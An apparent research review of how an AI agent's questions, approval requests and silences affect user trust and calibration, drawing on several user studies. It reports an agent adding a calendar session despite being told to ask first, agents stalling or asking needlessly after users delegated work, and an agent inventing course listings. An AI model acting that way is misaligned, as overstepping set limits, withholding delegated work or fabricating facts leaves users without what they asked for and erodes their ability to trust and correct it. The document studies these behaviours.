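In one scenario, a user taking a language class connects an agent to her calendar and tells it always to get her confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. On day 2, the agent proposes a session at eight the next evening, says it hasn't changed anything yet, and adds the session once she agrees. On day 4, it adds a similar session without asking and then tells her. The evening was free and the session was correct, so the agent's only error was ignoring her request.

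At three points in a simulated week, participants rated their trust in agents like this on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change from one rating to the next.

| Earlier behaviour | Later behaviour | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the user's request | Followed it | +0.17 |
| Followed it | Ignored it | −1.86 |
| Ignored it | Followed it | +1.27 |
| Ignored it | Ignored it | −0.44 |

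Trust in an agent fell by nearly two points after one lapse, even though the result was correct. When an agent followed the request, ignored it and then followed it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants thought the agent's last action was entirely appropriate (4.71), but in several comments they said they weren't sure it would keep behaving that way.

Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. The incomplete recovery seems sensible here, because an agent that has ignored one instruction in three deserves less trust than one that has followed all three. A user whose trust recovered fully would trust the agent too much. This doesn't apply to the drivers whose trust recovered after a takeover, because their car had handed back control as its designers intended.

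Participants also compared pairs of agents. When both agents did equally good work, participants preferred the one that respected the user's wishes about approval in 88.3% of comparisons. This held whether the user's wishes matched their own (85.7%) or not (90.6%), so they seem to have judged the agents by what the user had asked for. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, they were judging integrity, since both agents had the same ability.

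The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. The user in the scenario had repeated her request the day before the agent ignored it, and the survey told participants that the agent hadn't asked. Someone who glances at her calendar and finds a useful session might hardly notice that. The survey also reminded participants of their previous trust rating, which may have encouraged them to change it. Participants only read about the agent, so its questions never interrupted them and its unrequested actions never saved them time. Both omissions probably favour the agent that asks.

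Language models can't yet stand in for people in such studies. Oh and colleagues also ran AI agents with simulated users and had two language models rate how much each user would trust the agent. Claude Opus 5 matched its user's preferred level of initiative in only 52.4% of cases, but the raters still gave it 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence. Across all the agents, the trust ratings followed the quality of an agent's work much more closely than its respect for the user's preferences. A developer who tested an agent only on simulated users could therefore miss the damage that an unauthorised action does to trust.

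### When asking lowers trust

In another week-long scenario, the agent kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead without it, and trust fell here too. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". Asking can break an instruction just as acting can, so it doesn't necessarily show respect for the user's authority.

People were nevertheless more forgiving of too little initiative than of too much. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between two agents. One respected the user's wishes about when to ask but made a small mistake, such as leaving a translation out of the notes for a review session. The other ignored those wishes, but its work was complete. When the user wanted to approve each action, participants chose the faulty agent that asked over the one that acted without asking in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had delegated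 the decision, they chose the faulty agent that acted in only 15.0% of comparisons, and otherwise preferred the one that asked needlessly.

The consequences of each mistake may explain this difference better than respect does. If the agent asks before it acts, the user can correct a missing translation before anything goes into her calendar. If she has delegated the task and the agent asks anyway, she only has to say yes. Asking is safer in both cases, though users might be less sympathetic to an agent that asked needlessly fifty times than to one that did so once.

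Current agents often seem to hesitate needlessly. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, agents finished without making a valid attempt in 77% of cases where the user wanted them to carry out the task by themselves. Even Claude Opus 5 did so in 46%. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill, but agents were also better at matching the preferences of users who wanted to review their work than those of users who wanted to delegate. People who want to delegate may therefore lose trust in an agent that is too cautious for them.

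### What people want an agent to ask about

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People chose the entire task in only 15.0% of responses, "a lot" in 25.8% and none in 16.0%. Because the question told them to assume that the AI was capable, doubts about its ability shouldn't explain why so few wanted to hand over everything, though some people may not have accepted that assumption. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling tended to want less of it.

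Some respondents were willing to delegate work to an agent as long as they made the final decision. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times, but to get approval before confirming any of them. Another wanted it to adjust how a health condition is managed without asking, except for major changes.

Such requests were less common than the quotations suggest. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they would like the AI to do a task. In only 8.8% of the usable answers, people explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves, while in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The question didn't mention approval, so the 8.8% includes only people who brought it up unprompted. Others may have taken it for granted, or not thought about it until an agent surprised them, as happened to the students with the email.

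The survey and the OpenClaw study also seem to conflict on communication. Survey respondents chose full automation for 25.3% of communication tasks, more than in any other area of life. In the OpenClaw study, the email was the task for which people most wanted the agent to ask. But survey respondents may have imagined an AI sending what they would have written, while the students had seen an agent send words they hadn't read. People asked about hypothetical agents may therefore underestimate how much they will want a preview.

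Respondents rated their trust in a team of a person and an AI at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.02 for an AI alone and 3.41 for a person alone. An agent that asks before acting forms such a team with its user, who may then trust the arrangement more without trusting the agent itself more. For example, a student who reads every email before it goes out may feel comfortable with an agent that she wouldn't trust to send one alone. This distinction fits Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust, quoted by Kraus and colleagues, which applies whether or not a person can monitor or control the other party.

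### Does it matter why the agent stopped?

An agent may stop because it is uncertain, because a rule requires it to, or because it lacks the authority to decide. Users could judge each kind of pause differently.

An agent's uncertainty most directly affects how able it seems, but the effect depends on what the agent doesn't know. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people new to agents using two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. One participant distrusted an agent that had planned a trip without asking how many beds they wanted or whether the room should overlook the pool. Even an excellent human travel agent would have had to ask, so asking would hardly have suggested incompetence. Failing to ask did more harm, because it suggested that the agent didn't know what mattered to the customer.

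An agent can also lose a user's trust by hiding uncertainty that the user later discovers. Another participant noticed that Manus had invented courses, and would have preferred it to admit that it didn't know or to say where to look. These interviews show how some people reason about an agent's questions, but Shome and colleagues didn't compare agents that admitted uncertainty with agents that concealed it, so the study doesn't establish how often or how strongly questions affect trust.

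A pause that follows a rule doesn't necessarily make an agent seem less capable. The language student had told her agent to ask, so when it did, she learned only that it followed instructions. The effect might be different if a company had imposed the rule. A user who never asked for the protection may see the pause as an obstacle, and she may think better of the agent's integrity only if she agrees with the rule.

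This concern is greater when the agent lacks authority. In Oh and colleagues' scenarios, the limit protected the user who rated the agent. If the folder agent refuses to delete the spreadsheet, the limit protects the colleague, while the user has to wait. A user who cares about the colleague's rights may trust the agent more, but one in a hurry may find it timid. None of these studies had an agent stop because the decision belonged to someone other than its user, so they don't show which reaction would be more common.

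Users may also misunderstand why an agent has stopped. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. It would have continued once they had signed in, but one participant thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me" before it had produced anything. The participant took a brief request for access as a handback, which suggests that an agent can't do the task.

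Operator sometimes froze without explaining why, such as when a website blocked it. Some participants then blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. An unexplained stop therefore doesn't always lower people's opinion of an agent, but it gives them a poor basis for deciding how much to trust it. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study similarly kept their trust in needless warnings as long as they could see what had caused the warnings.

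A little evidence suggests that proposing a next step also helps. In the robot tutor study, trust rose reliably with suggestions, which include a next step, unlike notifications. However, the groups were too small to settle the matter. Users' requests are consistent with this evidence, since 15 of the 20 OpenClaw users asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. A preview shows users what the agent is about to do, so they can judge its work and whether it should go ahead.

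Operator could have applied this by showing an outline first and then saying, "To put this into Google Slides, I need you to sign in. I'll make the slides after that." The outline would have given the participant some evidence of Operator's ability, and the message would have explained the real reason for the pause and who would do the rest. For the spreadsheet, the folder agent could say, "A colleague on another team created this file, so I haven't deleted it. Shall I ask her whether she still needs it?" The user can then see that the agent has a next step and lacks only the colleague's permission.

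## Does being asked lead people to rely on an agent when they should?

If the folder agent's questions make its user trust it more, she will probably approve more of its proposals. That helps her when the proposals are right but harms her when they are wrong. To find out whether the questions improve her judgment, a researcher has to compare how often she approves right proposals with how often she approves wrong ones.

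### How to measure calibration

Suppose a user works with two versions of an agent, first one that never asks questions, then one that asks a few before it starts. Each version proposes what to do with 100 files, and 80 of its proposals are right.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Right proposals she accepts | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
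| Wrong proposals she accepts | 8 of 20 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Difference | 35 points | 5 points |

Her trust has risen, but she has almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones, a loss of what Lee and See call resolution.

Counting her correct decisions would hide this. She makes 72 with the first version and 78 with the second, because most proposals are right and she now accepts nearly all of them. Whether she is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong proposal does five times as much harm as refusing a right one, her mistakes do 60 units of harm with the first version and 94 with the second.

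A study of calibration therefore needs cases in which the agent is wrong, and the researcher has to know which ones they are.

### Approving plans and steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action, such as buying currency, in a simulated environment.

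Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could control the execution by approving each action, giving feedback on it or choosing a different one. Others could do both or neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other. They compared trust in the execution with the actual result.

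| | No control | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

(The last row leaves out tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse.)

Control over the agent had no reliable overall effect on any of these measures, or on people's general trust in the agent. Participants' calibration scores were no better than the 50% they would have got by trusting every plan, since half of the agent's original plans were top quality and half were flawed.

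The results for individual tasks show that people's trust depended little on the plan. They were calculated from the published scores and cover the 63 people who had no control.

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency transactions | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
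| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the currency plan, which never worked, about as often as the flight plan, which almost always did.

The table also shows a weakness in the measure. Participants had to say whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, but He and colleagues scored their answers against the plan's quality. This scoring counted trust in the credit card plan as wrong, though the plan worked 78% of the time, and trust in the plan for Japan as right, though it worked 6% of the time. Participants wouldn't have scored much better against the results, since their trust didn't follow those either.

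He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they looked convincing. All the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

Even a careful reader could miss the flaw in the currency plan. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but because the plan mentioned both transactions, a reader would have noticed the problem only by thinking about how the agent would carry out the step. Even after the execution, 52% of the people with no control trusted the outcome, which was wrong every time.

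Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on this task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the average quality of the plans overall, mainly because people damaged good ones. With the alarms, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't control the execution, and from 89% to 82% among those who could.

One reason is that a plan that already has the top score can only get worse. People may also take the editing tools as a sign that something needs fixing. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, and deleting a step also removed everything nested under it. Some found the plans too detailed, so they may have cut details that the agent needed. They also couldn't see how the agent would interpret a changed step until execution began, when they could no longer go back to the plan.

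Control over the execution was more useful for the trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With control over each action, people got a correct result in 22% or 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% without. Even with that control, more than three-quarters ended up with the wrong trip.

Most participants were actively engaged. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could control the execution intervened at least once. They found the work more demanding and were less confident in whichever stage they controlled. But calibration improves only if confidence falls more for bad plans than for good ones.

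GPT-3.5 is an old model, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. The findings about people may stay relevant longer, since a better agent's mistakes could be just as hard to see in a plan. They suggest that approving the folder agent's plan shouldn't count as approving every deletion that follows, because even plans with the top score in the study led to a wrong result about a third of the time.

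### What people check after they answer a question

In that experiment, people reviewed the agent's proposals. Clarifying questions come earlier, before there is anything to review, but they can still change how carefully people look at the result.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Each person made three decisions. One recommendation met every requirement in the person's instructions, and the other two each broke one requirement.

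For example, the instructions required the lock to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. It would then respect that preference but might suggest an arrangement that took longer than a week.

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood them better. They also spent less time reviewing its recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

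People were more likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A question about installation could instead have made them look more closely at the installation, but research on conversation gave Zheng and colleagues reason to expect the result they found. When one person asks a question and the other answers it, both get evidence that they understand each other well enough to continue. A user may extend that impression from the preference she stated to the rest of the recommendation.

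Suppose the folder agent asks the user which of two reports is final. She answers, and the agent keeps the right report but moves it into a folder she had said not to touch. She may be less likely to notice this mistake than if the agent had never asked about the reports.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation. People who had stated their preferences received suggestions that matched them, which is a good reason to accept a suggestion but not to overlook a broken requirement. People could find the broken requirement by comparing the recommendation with the instructions, but only 6 of 21 people in a pilot study did.

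Two-thirds of the recommendations contained an error, a far higher share than a good assistant would produce. If nearly all of them had been right, spending less time on review would often have been sensible. The danger is that users can't tell from a good question whether the assistant has followed the rest of their instructions.

The type of question may also matter. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which questions that made people reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims. "Which report is final?" needs only a fact, while "If I keep this one, the March figures will be gone. Is that all right?" prompts the user to think about a consequence, which might keep her attention on the result. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of question directly.

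### When the system says it isn't sure

Two earlier experiments tested what happens when a system openly admits uncertainty.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model that sorted photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal. The model handed the hardest photographs back to people. In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 of these. They saw no message with a quarter of the photographs. With the rest, they learned that the model had deferred to a person, what it had predicted, or both.

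People were most accurate when they learned only that the model had deferred, answering correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, though they didn't measure how long people spent on each photograph.

Seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate on average. When they saw it without being told about the deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the model had judged correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. The fall was larger because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so correct predictions could improve fewer of their answers than wrong predictions could worsen.

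The experimenters had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help on balance only when the model was right more than 63% of the time (8.7 ÷ 13.8). It was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions would still have done slight harm.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact results to hold for other datasets or for experts. But their experiment gives a reason to be careful about pairing a pause with a proposal, even though research on trust suggests that people respond well to this. If the agent is unsure, its proposal may please the user and also mislead her. An offer to ask the colleague about the spreadsheet avoids this, because it doesn't push the user towards keeping or deleting the file.

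A system can also give an answer and say that it might be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions. Expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance on the AI and made people's own answers more accurate, especially when the AI used the first person, as in the paper's title. This is an improvement in calibration rather than a general loss of trust.

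The exact words can make a big difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that came with various phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". Few people would say that the last two differ much in meaning. (The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of that gap could be chance.)

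Because people respond so strongly to phrases like "I'm not sure", a system has to use them more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose people accept 80% of plain answers and 40% of those that begin with "I'm not sure". If the system adds the phrase to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, people will accept 56% of the wrong answers and 76% of the right ones. If it adds the phrase to 30% of both, they will accept 68% of both, which makes them more cautious but no better at spotting errors.

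Similarly, an agent's question is a useful warning if the agent asks mostly when it is likely to be wrong. If it asks at random, the user can't learn anything from the fact that it asked.

### How reliance changes with experience

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but people may use the same agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026.

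New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. At first they approve each action, and later they let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though some of the rise in interruptions may result directly from the change in approvals. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt.

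The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get approval (11%). Users interrupted to give the agent technical context or correct it 32% of the time, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Claude sorted these reasons into categories, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

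There was no similar agent that asked less, so we don't know whether people came to trust this one because it asked when it was unsure. Reliance might have grown just as much without the questions, and there are at least three other explanations for the trend.

The experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published them had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would rarely have used it that much. The average could therefore have risen even if nobody had changed their habits.

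Some users may have turned on automatic approval because they were tired of Claude Code's permission prompts, which were separate from the questions the agent chose to ask. If so, the trend toward automatic approval shows the effect of too much asking.

The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have relied on the agent more because it had become more reliable, as calibrated users should.

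The logs also don't show whether experienced users relied on the agent at the right times. To find out, Anthropic would have to know how often the agent was wrong in the turns that nobody interrupted. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching most of the agent's mistakes or hardly any.

The figures also come from a way of working that is disappearing, because Anthropic is replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. When the check blocks a risky action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. New users will therefore start by giving the agent roughly as much freedom as earlier users gave it after months of experience, before they have had a chance to learn when it makes mistakes.

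### Confidence without validity

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who trust agents get better work out of them. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants used the coding agent GitHub Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

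The task instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. By default, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This was a trap, because the model would appear to be about 90% accurate when it had only learned to reproduce the agent's own definition of leaving.

Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were much more confident in their results (rank correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than anyone else's. Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 fell into the trap without noticing.

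The study could have missed a moderate link between trust and validity. Ma and colleagues could score only 17 pieces of work for validity, and with that number a correlation has to be almost 0.5 to be statistically significant. They present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Still, the link with confidence was strong enough to detect with 20 participants.

Seven of the 12 novices in data science left more of the work to the agent than they had said they would. One designer had expected to lead the work but sent the agent only two messages, the second asking whether it had met all the requirements. The work was complete, but the designer couldn't explain how any of it had been done.

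People who were more closely involved got less done. Those who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of it, compared with 76% for the others. A user with a deadline may therefore have a reason to rely on an agent more than she can justify.

Ma and colleagues didn't vary whether the agent asked questions, so their study can't show whether asking would have helped. The agent could have stopped and said, "The data doesn't show who left. How should I define leaving?" That would have brought the problem to everyone's attention. But Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that participants who had chosen a definition might have felt the matter was settled and been even less likely to check how the agent had used it.

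### When no question comes

If an agent usually asks when it is unsure, its user may come to rely on its silence, as people did in the alarm experiments. Relying on silence makes sense only if the agent notices most of its own problems.

One study offers a hint that being asked leads people to rely on an agent when they should. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that organises university seminars by inviting speakers, tracking their replies and filling the available dates. When its rules don't cover a situation, such as a speaker wanting to appear by video, it stops and asks. It then turns the answer into a rule so that it doesn't have to ask again.

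Ten people used the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their ratings of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their comfort with letting it write and send emails by itself rose from about 3 to 4.3. They remained wary of letting it send emails asking a speaker for clarification, because those called for judgment that no rule covered.

The flags were useful, but at least one person was already checking less because of them. This participant called the flagging of unexpected problems one of the system's most important features and had started to skim everything else, explaining, "It flags when it doesn't know." Another had skimmed a reply and thought the matter was closed until a flag showed that it wasn't.

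Two organisers then used the system for three real events, each over 4 to 12 days. They approved every action themselves, so these trials don't show what happens when people stop checking the system's actions. Long and colleagues didn't measure in either part of the study whether the growing reliance was justified. They also didn't test a version without flags, and participants had other reasons to feel more comfortable, since the system was learning their writing style and they were getting used to it.

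In a separate test with 100 messages, the system was right 93% of the time about whether a message needed a person's attention. The other 7% combines missed problems with needless flags, and a user who skims needs to know how many problems the system missed.

Whether skimming is wise depends on whether the agent asks about more problems than the user would have found herself. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 files in a folder need a colleague's decision, and a user who checks the agent's whole list would spot 7 of them. If the agent asks about 9 and she stops checking the rest, she is better off and saves a lot of time. If it asks about only 6 and she stops checking, its questions have made the work less safe than if it had never asked, even if each one was worth asking.

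The agent could reduce this risk by telling her which problems it will ask about and which it can't detect. It could say, "I'll ask before I delete anything that belongs to someone else, but I can't tell whether a report is out of date." She could then rely on the agent to check who owns a file and keep checking the dates herself. Her trust would then have what Lee and See call specificity, as long as the agent's description of itself is accurate.

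Researchers have tested reliance on silence with alarms, but hardly at all with agents. In the closest experiment, by Zheng and colleagues, people were more likely to accept errors in the parts of a recommendation that the assistant had asked about than in the parts it hadn't. That doesn't fit the simplest account of reliance on silence, in which people take the absence of a question as a sign that all is well. However, the participants used the assistant for only three decisions, which gave them little time to learn when it asked.

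A direct test would need more time. One group could work for several days with an agent that stops to ask whenever it encounters someone else's file, and a second group with an agent that never asks. Both agents would then propose deleting a colleague's file without saying whose it was. If fewer people in the first group noticed that the file was a colleague's, the experimenters could weigh the errors they missed against those the questions had prevented on earlier days.
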